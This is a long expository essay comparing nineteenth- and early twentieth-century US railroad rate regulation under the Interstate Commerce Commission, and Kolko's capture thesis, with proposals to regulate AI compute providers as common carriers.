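# Railroad Rate Regulation as a Model for Governing AI Compute

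## Common carriers, rate regulation and the AI compute supply chain

Railroad rate regulation is public control of the prices that railroads charge to carry goods and passengers. In the United States, the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), a federal agency, regulated railroads, and later trucks, from 1887 to 1995. Many nineteenth-century farmers and merchants could reach only one railroad, so its rates largely determined whether they could sell at a profit. AI developers depend in a similar way on compute, the processing capacity they use to train and run their models. This capacity comes mainly from specialized chips in data centers, and a few companies make the chips and own the data centers.

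Comparisons between AI and railroads are usually about money. Wooldridge (2025), for instance, likens the present AI boom to the nineteenth-century railway boom in *AI's Future May Be Written in Railroads' Past*. The comparison can also be about control. It then raises the questions of whether the law should make the few firms that control a facility everyone needs serve everyone at fair prices, and whether that would make AI safer.

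A duty to serve would stop a cloud company from denying chips to a rival AI lab or an outside safety researcher. It would also let more people train powerful models, and some of them may be careless or malicious. The effects of price control are just as mixed. A ceiling on the price of compute would make training cheaper and perhaps faster, while a floor would slow it and enrich the owners of the chips.

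In the 1960s the historian Gabriel Kolko argued that the railroads wanted federal regulation and shaped it to suit themselves. If he was right, and if other industries follow the same pattern, a commission set up to restrain Amazon or Nvidia might end up serving their interests.

### What a common carrier owes its customers

A common carrier is a business that must by law serve everyone who makes a lawful, reasonable request, on reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025), a Vanderbilt University policy paper, traces the idea back to the Roman Empire and medieval Europe and identifies two core obligations, to serve all comers and to treat them equally. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which created the ICC, also required railroads to charge reasonable prices and publish them.

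None of these duties protects shippers much on its own. A railroad that must accept every shipment but may charge any price can refuse a customer by quoting more than he can pay. A price that is reasonable on average can still ruin a small shipper if his larger competitor gets a rebate, which is an often secret discount from the published price. Publishing prices lets the small shipper find out when this happens.

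Two phrases in the definition are open to dispute. Nondiscrimination means the same price and quality of service for *similarly situated* customers, so a carrier may charge less per ton for a full trainload than for a single crate if the trainload costs less per ton to haul. The duty to serve covers only *lawful, reasonable* requests, so any safety exception would have to treat the refused request as unlawful or unreasonable.

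Common carriage differs from antitrust, licensing and public ownership. Antitrust enforcers challenge particular mergers, cartels and abuses to preserve competition, and mostly leave prices to the competitors. Lawmakers turn to common carriage when they doubt that competition will protect customers. Under licensing, a government decides who may enter a business, while a common-carrier duty governs what a firm already in business owes its customers. Under public ownership, the state supplies the service itself.

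Structural separation, a policy closely related to common carriage, bars the owner of an essential facility from competing in the markets that depend on it. Ramzanali gives the example of the 1906 law that separated railroads from coal mining. A railroad that owns no mines has much less reason to overcharge mines owned by others, so separation reduces the motive for the discrimination that common carriage forbids.

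### How a regulator arrives at a price

"Reasonable" needs a number eventually. Rate regulation is public control of the prices a company may charge, by a ceiling, a floor or both, and the standard way to find the number is cost-of-service pricing. The regulator works out how much revenue would cover the company's costs and pay its investors a fair return:

**revenue = operating cost + depreciation + (allowed return × rate base)**

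The company's allowed revenue is R = O + D + rB. Operating cost (O) covers wages, fuel or electricity, and repairs. Depreciation (D) is the part of the original investment that wears out or goes out of date in the year. The rate base (B) is the value of the capital on which the company may earn a return, and r is the allowed percentage return. The regulator then divides R among customers to set prices.

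An invented example shows how the parts interact. Suppose a data center cost $10 billion, spends $2 billion a year on power and staff, and may earn 8%. If the equipment lasts five years, depreciation is $2 billion a year, and in the first year

R = 2 + 2 + (0.08 × 10) = $4.8 billion.

If customers rent 1.5 billion chip-hours, the price is $3.20 an hour. If the regulator instead assumes that the same $10 billion of equipment will last forty years, which is closer to the life of a bridge or a tunnel, depreciation drops to $0.25 billion, R to $3.05 billion and the price to about $2.03. The change in assumed life lowers the price by more than a third, and the company is better placed than the regulator to guess how long the equipment will last.

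The company's entire profit is the last term, rB, so a firm that wants to earn more has a reason to invest more, even if the investment isn't needed.

### What it takes to prove capture

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines regulation as captured when the regulated industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns it away from the public interest and toward the industry's own interest. People also use the term more loosely, for anything from bribery to a ruling they dislike.

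Anyone who alleges capture must therefore do three things. First, they must define the public interest in a way that evidence or argument could refute. Second, they must show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry. Third, they must show that the industry intended the shift and worked toward it effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The requirement of intent and action means that capture cannot be inferred, as it often is, from an industry's gains alone. George Stigler, the Chicago economist whose 1971 article founded the economic theory of capture, advised scholars to deduce a regulation's intended effects from its actual effects. Carpenter and Moss reply that an industry may gain from a rule by coincidence, by a regulator's mistake, or because a rule that serves the public also suits the industry. They quote the economist Roger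 Noll, who pointed out that all regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is virtually certain to find some. On this standard, a rise in railroad profits after 1887 would not by itself prove capture. Carpenter and Moss concede that so strict a standard will miss some real capture.

The public-interest condition is the weaker of the two. Engstrom (2013) objects that the usual definition of capture assumes some conception of the public interest, so every claim of capture depends on a difficult counterfactual. Carpenter and Moss decline to say whether the public interest should be defined by the repeated decisions of democratic majorities or by the calculations of welfare economists. In a later ProMarket article, Carpenter suggests deriving it from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld.

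That works reasonably well for an agency that strays from its statute, but it cannot work for the charge that an industry shaped the statute, because then the statute itself is in dispute. Capture at the founding means that the industry bent the law, or the design of the agency, when legislators created the agency. Capture acquired later means that the agency began with a public purpose and the industry turned it to its own ends afterward. Carpenter and Moss's definition covers both, since it refers to regulation "in law or application". Evidence for capture at the founding lies in drafts, lobbying records and votes from before the agency began work, and evidence for later capture lies in how the agency behaved over the following decades.

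In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer soon to become attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the 1887 Act. Olney expected the ICC to lean toward the railroads as it aged, and wrote, "The part of wisdom is not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it." Scholars have cited the letter ever since as proof that the ICC was captured early. Carpenter and Moss read it as a prediction by one interested observer. It is not direct evidence of what the commissioners did, and it is little evidence of who had wanted the Act five years before.

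Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation but the public is still better off than with none, and strong when the public would do better to abolish the regulation or replace it entirely. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common. They also describe "corrosive" capture, in which firms get rules loosened or left unenforced, whereas Stigler worried about firms that acquire regulation to keep competitors out. For an AI safety regulator, corrosive capture looks at least as dangerous as the kind Stigler described, since firms can more easily agree on lower compliance costs than on barriers that would hurt some of them.

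### The compute supply chain in 2026

AI developers get compute through a chain of suppliers, and some stages of the chain offer far more choice than others. Analysts call a stage a chokepoint when it has so few suppliers that whoever controls them controls every later stage.

The narrowest chokepoint is lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that use it. *Chinese Competitors Aren't Eroding ASML's EUV Core Monopoly* (Sirois, 2026) reports that these machines are sold out through 2028. ASML has promised to expand capacity, according to *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026), but customers are already trying to secure orders for 2030.

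Most of those machines go to foundries, factories that make chips to other companies' designs. The Taiwanese company TSMC took 72.5% of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). That figure includes simpler chips for cars and appliances as well as AI chips, so it is only a rough guide to who makes AI processors. Capacity for advanced chips is tight, with TSMC's 5/4- and 3-nanometer lines fully booked. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) attributes part of the industry's growth to continued supply constraints in the advanced processes used for AI chips.

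TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that TSMC's challengers Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometer chips to market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC. Those chips were for laptops and phones, so they do not yet give AI labs a second manufacturer for their processors.

Nvidia is the largest designer of AI chips, and AMD is a rival. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also design their own AI chips but remain large customers of Nvidia. The processors need high-bandwidth memory beside them to supply data, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it.

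Most developers rent this hardware from cloud companies, the largest of which are called hyperscalers. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon held 26% of the cloud infrastructure market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). A year earlier the three had 29%, 20% and 13%. Customers moved mostly among the three companies, whose combined share slipped only from 62% to 61% while the quarterly market grew by 55% to $168 billion.

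Whether 61% is alarming depends on the comparison. Ramzanali, using slightly older data that put the three companies' share at about two-thirds, compares it with the shares of the top three US airlines (63%), fixed broadband providers (68%) and commercial banks (35%). All three industries are heavily regulated, but none is a monopoly like the only railroad through a prairie town. The cloud figures also cover ordinary business computing. For AI, Ramzanali cites an estimate that the same three companies operate about six in ten of the world's AI data centers.

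Competition is strongest at the end of the chain, among the models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all build frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability of their time, and several Chinese companies release models that anyone can download and run. A business unhappy with one model can often switch to another with modest changes to its software. But these rivals are less independent than they look. In *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, a 2026 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Ramzanali notes that Microsoft is among the largest investors in OpenAI and that all three hyperscalers have significant stakes in Anthropic.

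| Stage | Main suppliers and latest shares | Choice for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML, the only supplier (Sirois) | None |
| Foundries, Q2 2026 | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% (Evertiq) | One dominant firm, with challengers |
| AI chip design | Nvidia the largest; AMD, Google, Amazon, Microsoft | One leader and several rivals |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Three firms |
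| Cloud, Q3 2026 | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, Oracle 4%, Alibaba 4%, SpaceX/xAI 3%, Anthropic 2%, CoreWeave 2% (Haranas) | Three large firms and a fringe |
| Frontier models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Chinese developers | Real competition |

The two companies in the chain closest to pure monopolies are ASML, which is Dutch, and TSMC, which is Taiwanese. A US commission could not simply set their prices as the ICC set railroad rates. The cloud market is less concentrated but easier to regulate under American law, which may be one reason proposals for utility-style regulation focus on it.

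### Where the likeness holds and where it breaks

The economic case for treating compute like a railroad begins with its high fixed costs and low marginal costs. Laying track is expensive, but sending one more carload over it costs little. A data center likewise takes billions of dollars to build and equip, but running an otherwise idle chip for another hour costs little more than the electricity.

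When businesses with high construction costs have idle capacity, each gains by accepting any price above the small extra cost of serving another customer, but if all of them do so, none recovers what it spent on construction. Railroads in this position fell into rate wars, then formed pools, which were agreements to share traffic or revenue so that no line gained by cutting prices. Where a railroad had no rival, it could make up the difference by charging customers more. Cloud companies are not in a rate war now because chips are in short supply, but their cost structure could produce one if they build more capacity than customers need.

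Ramzanali's essay adds high barriers to entry, economies of scale and high switching costs, which are familiar from other utilities. Cloud pricing also resembles railroad pricing. His earlier paper describes private discounts for customers who commit to spend a certain amount, so one buyer can't tell what another pays. Some of these discounts may reflect real savings, as a trainload rate does, and some may be closer to the old railroad rebates.

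He also counts it as a similarity that cloud companies produce their service in one place and deliver it over a network. But this is partly a difference, because a railroad's power came from geography. A farmer in Nebraska could not ship his wheat over a line in Ohio and had no alternative unless someone built a second railroad nearby, whereas an AI developer in Nebraska can rent chips in Ohio or Finland. Cloud customers are tied to a provider by the cost of leaving, which includes rewriting software, moving large stores of data, and paying the "egress" fees that providers charge for taking data out. A legislature can reduce those costs directly by banning the fees or requiring common standards, without setting prices.

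AI chips also go out of date within years, whereas a railroad tunnel carries trains for generations. Cost-of-service pricing works poorly when each new generation of equipment does the same work for less money. Suppose the regulator in the earlier example sets a price that recovers $10 billion over five years, and in the third year new chips appear that do the same work for half the capital. The old data center's "reasonable" price is then well above what a newcomer needs to charge. Either the owner fails to recover its investment, or the regulator protects it from the newcomer and the price ceiling becomes a price floor.

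The last difference may matter most for safety. A common carrier serves the public, while a company that hauls only its own goods on its own line has no duty to carry anyone else's. Several leading AI developers are much like that private company. Google trains its models on its own chips in its own data centers, and Meta is building data centers for itself. Ramzanali's proposed rules deliberately exclude such private clouds because companies of every size run their own computers and regulating them all would be unmanageable. He accepts that developers could therefore still integrate vertically by using in-house compute. A common-carrier law drawn this way would cover labs that rent compute, but some of the most powerful models could be developed in data centers it did not cover.

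## What the Interstate Commerce Commission could and could not do, 1887 to 1920

### Why railroads cut rates, pooled and discriminated

Most of the practices that Congress outlawed in 1887 followed from the high fixed costs that drove railroads into rate wars. Suppose two lines run between Chicago and New York, and each needs $50 a carload to cover its trains, its track and its debts. Adding one more car to a half-empty train costs only $20. If one line cuts its rate to $45, the other earns more by quoting $40 than by losing the traffic. The two keep undercutting each other until the rate reaches $20, and neither can pay its bondholders.

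In most industries, the weaker firm would then close and prices would recover. But a railroad could not move its track, so a bankrupt line usually kept running under a court-appointed receiver and paid less interest than its solvent rivals.

In *Railroads*, Ripley (1912) thought the rate wars of the early 1900s were as severe as those of a generation before. He reports that during 1905 the rate on coffee from New Orleans to St. Paul fell from 40 cents per hundred pounds to 15, and the rate on sugar fell from 32 cents to 10.

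Railroads tried to end these rate wars with pools, in which they split a route's shipments or revenue by agreed shares. Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1987), in *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*, write that railroads openly formed cartels in nearly all the long-haul markets of the period, but with only partial success. American courts would not enforce a pooling contract, so a member could leave at any time. A member could also secretly cut its rates, carry more than its share, and then demand a larger share at the next negotiation. New lines outside the pool could undercut everyone in it.

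Railroads usually cheated by giving rebates. If a railroad lowered its published rate, its rivals matched the cut within days and it earned less from every customer. A secret refund to one large oil refiner brought in the refiner's traffic and left the other customers paying full price. Large shippers demanded these refunds, and railroads paid because they feared losing the business, according to Constitutional Law Reporter's *Railroad Regulation Under the Elkins and Hepburn Acts*. In *The Heart of the Railroad Problem*, even Parsons (1906), a fierce critic of the railroads, thought that they discriminated partly under pressure.

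High fixed costs also explain why a short trip could cost more than a long one. The Wabash railroad charged 15 cents per hundred pounds to carry goods to New York from Peoria, Illinois, but 25 cents from Gilman, which is 86 miles nearer. More lines competed for traffic at Peoria, so the Wabash had to accept a low rate there and charged more where customers had less choice.

Railroads defended this pricing before Congress by arguing that through traffic, even at a low rate, helped pay for the track, and that local shippers would have to pay even more without it. The argument is sound if local rates cover only the costs that through traffic does not, but much weaker if the railroad already charges local customers as much as they will pay. Gilligan and colleagues put short-haul rates before 1887 at or near monopoly levels.

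### Munn, Wabash and the two bills

The states acted before Congress did. In the early 1870s, several midwestern legislatures limited railroad rates under pressure from the Granges, a movement of farmers' associations. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the Supreme Court upheld a ceiling on what Chicago grain warehouses could charge, reasoning that an owner who devotes property to a public use must accept public regulation of it. The Court applied the same reasoning to railroad rates in companion cases.

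Nine years later the Court took most of this power away. Illinois had prosecuted the Wabash over the Gilman and Peoria shipments, under a state law against short-haul discrimination. In *Wabash v. Illinois* (1886) the Court held that a state could not regulate rates for a journey that crossed its border, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate interstate commerce. Ripley reports a Senate committee's estimate that about three-quarters of railroad traffic was interstate by then. After *Wabash*, no government regulated the rates on that traffic.

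Both chambers had passed railroad bills months before the decision. Members had introduced more than 150 bills in nearly twenty years, according to the reference entry *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)*. The decision probably hurried the final bargain, though some accounts, including Constitutional Law Reporter's, say it forced a reluctant Congress to act.

*Congress and Railroad Regulation* (Poole and Rosenthal 1994) traces the main bills to regulate railroads. In 1874 the House passed a bill by George McCrary of Iowa for a board that could draw up schedules of maximum rates, but the Senate never took it up. John Reagan, a Texas Democrat and former postmaster general of the Confederacy, then took the lead. He had doubted that Congress could regulate railroads at all until *Munn v. Illinois* changed his mind.

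Reagan wanted fixed rules. His bill banned rebates, pools and higher charges for shorter trips, and it let shippers sue over violations that harmed them. Senator Shelby Cullom, an Illinois Republican, wanted a commission with discretion. The version of his bill that the Senate passed in 1885 prohibited rebates and unreasonable rates but had only a weak short-haul rule and left pools legal. Cullom's supporters expected the commissioners to curb abuses of short-haul pricing and to supervise the pools.

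The House passed Reagan's bill in January 1885 by 161 to 75, and the Senate passed Cullom's a month later by 43 to 12, but the two chambers could not agree. The same thing happened in 1886. Their eventual compromise gave Cullom his commission and Reagan the ban on pools and a firmer short-haul rule. It passed both chambers by wide margins in January 1887, and President Cleveland signed it on February 4.

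Cullom's committee had proposed a short-haul rule that compared only trips beginning at the same place. That version would have allowed the rates at issue in *Wabash*, since the Gilman and Peoria shipments began in different towns and ended in the same one. The final text covered any shorter trip that lay within a longer one on the same line and in the same direction.

Neither bill was meant to lower rates generally. Ripley explains that an 1874 Senate report had made cheaper transport its main aim, but rate wars and better equipment then brought rates down. By 1886 Cullom's committee considered unjust discrimination the chief evil. Buck (2025) points out in *Railroad Regulation Reinterpreted* that the committee's report also had the broader purpose of controlling the growing influence of corporate power.

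### What the 1887 Act contained

The text in the National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)* has 24 sections. Several of them concern salaries, offices and starting dates. The sections that governed the railroads and the Commission were these:

| Section | Rule | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All charges must be reasonable and just | Traffic within one state is exempt |
| 2 | Equal charges for like service; no rebates | Applies under "substantially similar circumstances and conditions" |
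| 3 | No undue preference for any person, place or kind of traffic; railroads must exchange traffic with connecting lines | No duty to let another railroad use tracks or terminals |
| 4 | No higher total charge for a shorter trip within a longer one | Same "substantially similar" test; the Commission may grant exceptions |
| 5 | No pools | No exceptions |
| 6 | Railroads must publish their rates and charge exactly those rates | Increases need ten days' notice, cuts need none |
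| 8–10 | Injured shippers recover damages; willful violators face fines of up to $5,000 per offense | A shipper must choose between the Commission and the courts |
| 11 | Five commissioners with no financial interest in railroads | No more than three from one party |
| 12–16 | The Commission investigates complaints and orders violations to stop | Only a court can enforce an order |
| 20 | Railroads must report their finances every year | Uniform accounts only if the Commission finds them practicable |

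Anyone could file a complaint with the Commission, even without having suffered direct damage. The railroad then had to satisfy the complaint or answer it. If the Commission investigated and found a violation, it issued a written report and ordered the railroad to stop or to compensate the shipper. A railroad that refused faced no penalty until the Commission persuaded a federal court to order compliance. The court could then charge the railroad up to $500 for each day it disobeyed.

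The Act declared unreasonable rates unlawful and let the Commission order railroads to stop violations, but it did not expressly authorize the Commission to set rates. This left open whether the Commission could prescribe a lower rate when it ordered a railroad to stop charging a high one.

Hilton's *The Consistency of the Interstate Commerce Act* (1966) examines whether the Act's provisions were compatible. They conflicted in at least one place, because the Act banned both pools and the discrimination that pools had restrained. Members of a working pool had little reason to offer special rates to each other's customers. Once Congress outlawed pools, each line again had to compete for through traffic, and the obvious ways to win it were secret rebates and low long-haul rates, which the Act also prohibited. The National Archives' commentary makes a similar point, that some provisions encouraged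 competition and others penalized it.

Section 4 eased the conflict somewhat, at least in principle. A railroad that cut its through rate below its local rates would have to cut the local rates as well, which made a rate war more expensive to start. It could also comply by raising the through rate. But this depended on how strictly the Commission and the courts read "substantially similar circumstances".

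### How the courts reduced the Commission's powers

The Commission itself loosened section 4 almost at once. It suspended the section for transcontinental lines on April 23, 1887, about a month after Cleveland named the commissioners, according to a volume on the new law by the trade journal The Railway Age. These lines competed with ships for traffic between the coasts.

According to Ripley, railroads at first obeyed the Commission's rate orders. Rebates were harder to investigate, because only the railroad and the shipper knew about a secret refund, and both had broken the law. In *Counselman v. Hitchcock* (1892), the Supreme Court upheld a grain shipper's right to refuse testimony that might incriminate him. Congress had to pass a broader immunity law the next year.

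Enforcement in court was also slow. The Act made the Commission's findings presumptively correct, but judges allowed railroads to introduce new evidence. A railroad could therefore withhold much of its case from the Commission and present it in court, so the Commission's hearing did not settle the facts.

Two Supreme Court decisions in 1897 weakened the Commission the most. The first, the Maximum Freight Rate case, began when the Commission ordered lower maximum rates from Cincinnati and Chicago to southern cities. The Court ruled in May that the Commission had no power to set rates. It reasoned that deciding whether a past rate was reasonable was a judicial act, while setting a future rate was a legislative one. Congress could delegate this legislative power only in clear words, which the 1887 Act did not contain.

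The wording of the Act supports the Court. McCrary's bill of 1874 had expressly granted the power to schedule maximum rates, so Congress knew how to write such a clause. Against the Court's reading, the Commission had been issuing rate orders for ten years, and section 1 had little effect without them. If the Commission condemned a rate of $1.00, the railroad could publish one of 98 cents, and the shipper would have to start a new case.

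In November, the Court's decision in the Alabama Midland case left the short-haul rule largely ineffective. Merchants in Troy, Alabama, paid higher freight rates on goods from the East than merchants in Montgomery, although some of Montgomery's freight passed through Troy on the way. The Court held that competition between railroads at Montgomery made conditions there dissimilar from those at Troy, so the rule in section 4 did not apply. Because railroads usually charged less to a farther point when they faced competition there, this exception covered most of the cases the rule was meant to prevent. Justice Harlan wrote in dissent that the decision went far toward making the Commission useless for practical purposes.

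The same year, the Court also ruled in the Trans-Missouri case that the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 prohibited railroads from fixing rates through joint associations, which had partly replaced the outlawed pools. The ruling left railroads with no legal way to agree on rates just as the Commission lost most of its power over rates.

Ripley titled his chapter on 1887 to 1905 "Emasculation of the Law". The Commission could still collect reports, hold hearings and seek injunctions against departures from published rates. But a 2015 Cato Institute article describes railroad regulation by 1905 as a stalemate, both in the Commission and in the courts.

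### What Congress added from 1903 to 1913

Railroads themselves had asked for the Elkins Act of 1903, which dealt with rebates. It made any departure from the published rate an offense and made both the railroad corporation and the shipper who took the rebate liable.

Ripley reports that rates in the spring of 1903 were more stable than ever before, but the coffee and sugar rate wars followed within two years. The Elkins Act punished a railroad for charging less than its published rate, but it did not prevent the railroad from publishing a lower one. Ripley credits the end of the wars to determined enforcement under President Theodore Roosevelt and then to the law of 1906. His account suggests other causes as well, since he attributes an earlier calm in 1900 partly to heavy traffic and railroad mergers.

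The Hepburn Act of 1906 reversed the Maximum Freight Rate decision by letting the Commission prescribe a maximum rate after a complaint and a hearing. *The Interstate Commerce Act Continued*, an annotated text of the amended law, shows that such an order could take effect in as little as thirty days. If a railroad objected, the railroad rather than the Commission now had to go to court. Congress left unclear how closely judges should examine an order. In 1910 the Supreme Court settled on a narrow review of whether the Commission had stayed within its powers, not whether the order was wise.

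Under the new power, the Commission could set maximum rates, but it could not stop a railroad from charging too little or block an increase before shippers began to pay it.

The Hepburn Act also let the Commission prescribe how railroads kept their books and forbid them to keep any others. Ripley considered this supervision extremely important. Under cost-of-service pricing, a railroad that chooses its own accounting methods can record a new bridge as a repair, which inflates its operating cost and therefore the revenue it is allowed.

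The Act's commodities clause separated railroads from other businesses by barring them from hauling goods they had produced or owned, except timber and supplies for their own use. Its main target was the coal railroads of Pennsylvania, which competed with the independent mines they served. In 1909 the Supreme Court upheld the clause but read it narrowly, so a railroad could still carry coal from a mining company whose stock it owned. Several railroads could therefore keep their mines by holding them through a separate corporation.

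The Mann-Elkins Act of 1910 closed two of the remaining gaps. The Commission could now suspend a proposed rate increase for up to ten months while it investigated, and the railroad had to prove that the increase was reasonable. Congress also struck "substantially similar circumstances and conditions" from section 4, which removed the basis of the Alabama Midland decision, though railroads could still ask the Commission for exceptions. A new Commerce Court heard appeals from the Commission's orders, but it was unpopular, and Congress abolished it in 1913.

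By then the Commission could set a maximum rate, but nobody knew the rate base, the property value on which a railroad's allowed return is calculated. In *Smyth v. Ames* (1898), the Supreme Court had ruled that rates must allow a fair return on the fair value of a railroad's property, but it listed several measures of value without choosing among them. The choice of measure could matter more than the percentage return. Suppose a line cost $100 million to build and would cost $150 million to rebuild. A 6% return would give its owners $6 million a year based on the original cost and $9 million based on the rebuilding cost.

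The Valuation Act of 1913 ordered the Commission to inventory the property of every interstate railroad and report its original cost, the cost of rebuilding it, and the rebuilding cost less depreciation. The work took well over a decade, during which prices changed greatly. The Act did not specify which of these figures should count as fair value.

### The refused increases and federal control

The Commission used its power of suspension almost immediately. In 1910 railroads in the East and the Midwest filed for general increases in freight rates, citing higher wages and operating expenses. Shippers organized against the increases. Their best-known lawyer, Louis Brandeis, later a Supreme Court justice, argued that the railroads should become more efficient before they raised rates. He called witnesses on "scientific management", the systematic study of how to organize work, and one of them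 estimated that railroads could save $1 million a day.

In February 1911 the Commission refused the increases, holding that the railroads had not proved they needed more revenue. Ripley, writing soon afterward, also thought they had presented their case poorly. Brandeis's figure of a million dollars a day was an efficiency expert's unaudited guess, but the law now placed the burden of proof on the railroads, so the Commission could refuse the increases without accepting his figure. The railroads tried again, and in 1914 the Commission granted part of a 5% increase.

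The Commission then lost control of rates during the First World War. By late 1917, loaded freight cars stood for miles outside the eastern ports, and the separate railroad companies could not clear them. President Wilson took control of the railroads at the end of December. Treasury Secretary William McAdoo ran them as a single system and could send traffic by any open route, regardless of who owned the track.

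The Federal Control Act of March 1918 guaranteed each company an annual payment equal to its average operating income over the three years to June 1917. It also let the government put new rates into effect at once. The Commission could no longer suspend an increase and could review it only after a complaint. That spring McAdoo ordered a rise in freight rates of about 25%. The companies got their railroads back on March 1, 1920, under a new Transportation Act that for the first time let the Commission set minimum rates.

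## Kolko's case that the railroads wanted federal regulation

In 1920 Congress gave the Commission power over minimum rates, which let it stop railroads from charging too little. The railroads' chief counsel, Alfred Thom, had asked for this power before a joint committee that Congress set up in 1916. His request doesn't fit the familiar story that farmers and merchants forced regulation on unwilling railroads.

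Gabriel Kolko offered a different story in *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916* (Kolko, 1965). He held that the railroads were "the most important single advocates of federal regulation" throughout those years. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Competition was destroying railroad profits.
2. Railroads tried to restrain it with pools, and the pools failed.
3. State laws threatened the railroads with something worse than federal control.
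4. Railroad leaders therefore sought a federal authority.
5. Each major railroad act reflected their aims.
6. The Commission, once it existed, served them.

According to Harbeson (1967), a review article also titled *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916*, Kolko conceded that the railroads did not, strictly speaking, deliberately start the movement for regulation, and that no bill could have passed without support from shippers. But he thought the shippers were too divided or inarticulate to lead, and that the railroads could always find some group of them to back the bills they favored.

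Kolko applied this idea to the first important bill, a ban on rebates. Independent oil producers in western Pennsylvania got a congressman to propose it in 1876, and more than 2,000 people signed petitions for it. Kolko argued that the producers' enemy was Standard Oil, which was getting the rebates, and that a railroad attorney had apparently drafted the bill. His critics dispute that the attorney drafted it. Kolko may have been right about the producers' motive, but if a shippers' petition can count as evidence of railroad influence, it is hard to say what would count against his thesis.

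### Why executives looked to Washington

Kolko had to show what railroad executives concluded from rate wars and broken pools, but he needed little new evidence that these had happened. Murray Rothbard, a libertarian economist, repeats much of Kolko's evidence in the Mises Institute's *Regulating the Railroads* and adds some of his own.

Kolko relies most on the testimony of Albert Fink, who ran the Joint Executive Committee, a large railroad pool. In an 1876 letter, Fink doubted that railroads could cooperate voluntarily and thought that government authority "may be required to some extent". Three years later he proposed to a Senate committee that competing railroads agree on a joint schedule of rates and submit it to a federal commission of experts. The schedule would become law if the commission found it just. An arbitrator would settle any dispute that might start a rate war, and the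 federal courts would enforce his decision. The plan would have given the pools the legal force they lacked.

Other executives made similar requests. John Wright, a director of the Pennsylvania Railroad, wrote in 1877 that the federal government should fix rates and prosecute anyone who departed from them. John Green, a vice president of the same company, told a House committee in 1884 that most railroads would be delighted to have a commission set their rates if those rates assured them 6% dividends. The bills that Reagan and Cullom were promoting guaranteed no dividends, so Green's remark is weak evidence that he supported them.

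The broadest evidence comes from the hearings that Cullom's committee held in 1885. Dozens of prominent railroad men testified, and all but one endorsed at least the principle of federal regulation. But endorsing the principle could mean supporting a board that only published complaints or one that dictated rates.

Charles Francis Adams Jr. chaired the Massachusetts Railroad Commission, which could investigate and advise but not give orders, and later became president of the Union Pacific. In 1879 he wrote a bill for a federal commission that would legalize pools and enforce them. In 1884 he told a Massachusetts congressman that under any bill "everything depends upon the men who, so to speak, are inside of it". Kolko read this as a cynical plan to control the regulator through appointments. But Adams, as a former regulator, may simply have trusted experts more than statutes.

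The evidence that executives feared the states is weaker for 1887 than for later years. Harbeson reports Kolko's view that railroads found state regulation punitive and harder to influence than federal regulation. That was plausible in the Midwest, where legislatures had capped rates. In New York, however, the head of the New York Central and its attorney came to favor a state commission. A few months before Congress acted, the *Wabash* decision had also barred states from regulating interstate rates, which reduced the threat from the states. States could still regulate traffic within their borders, and by 1911 railroad presidents were complaining about state commissions that were less considerate than the federal one.

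### What the railroads got from each law

Kolko's claim about the statutes is easiest to judge by setting what railroad leaders favored beside what they opposed or failed to get:

| Law | What they favored and got | What they opposed or failed to get |
|---|---|---|
| 1887 Act | A ban on rebates, published rates, a commission | Legal pools (the Act banned pools outright) |
| Elkins Act, 1903 | Penalties for shippers who took rebates; filed rates made binding | Legal pools, which the Senate's version had allowed |
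| Hepburn Act, 1906 | Stiffer penalties for rebates, fewer free passes, 30 days' notice of rate changes | Commission power over maximum rates, which they had fought in an earlier bill |
| Mann-Elkins Act, 1910 | The Commerce Court, a firmer short-haul rule | Legal agreements on rates; they had to accept the suspension of rate increases |

Three of the four laws withheld what railroads wanted most, the right to agree on rates. If railroads had dominated Congress, they should have won that right at least once.

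Kolko's defenders can answer that the laws achieved much of what a pool would have. A pool has to make members' prices visible to each other and punish members who cheat. Published rates made prices visible, and the rebate ban made secret discounting a crime, so railroads could report each other to the government. A notice period slowed open price cuts, and the short-haul rule made them more expensive. Hilton thought the wording of the 1887 Act almost compelled railroads to set rates jointly. He later concluded that the laws of 1903 to 1910 completed what Congress had begun, stabilizing the railroad cartels without pooling.

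The Elkins Act is Kolko's best evidence that the railroads wanted federal regulation. Alexander Cassatt became president of the Pennsylvania Railroad in 1899. When he tried to stop paying rebates to Carnegie Steel, Andrew Carnegie and the railroad owner George Gould threatened to build competing lines. In 1901 Cassatt had his general counsel, James Logan, draft a federal bill against rebates. Logan told reporters that it would free railroads from "the dictation of the great shippers", and Congress passed a version of it with hardly any opposition.

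Here a railroad lawyer wrote the bill, announced its purpose and largely got his way. That meets the part of Carpenter and Moss's test about the industry's intent and action. But rebates to large shippers had also hurt their smaller rivals, so the law may have served both the public and the railroads, in which case it was not capture.

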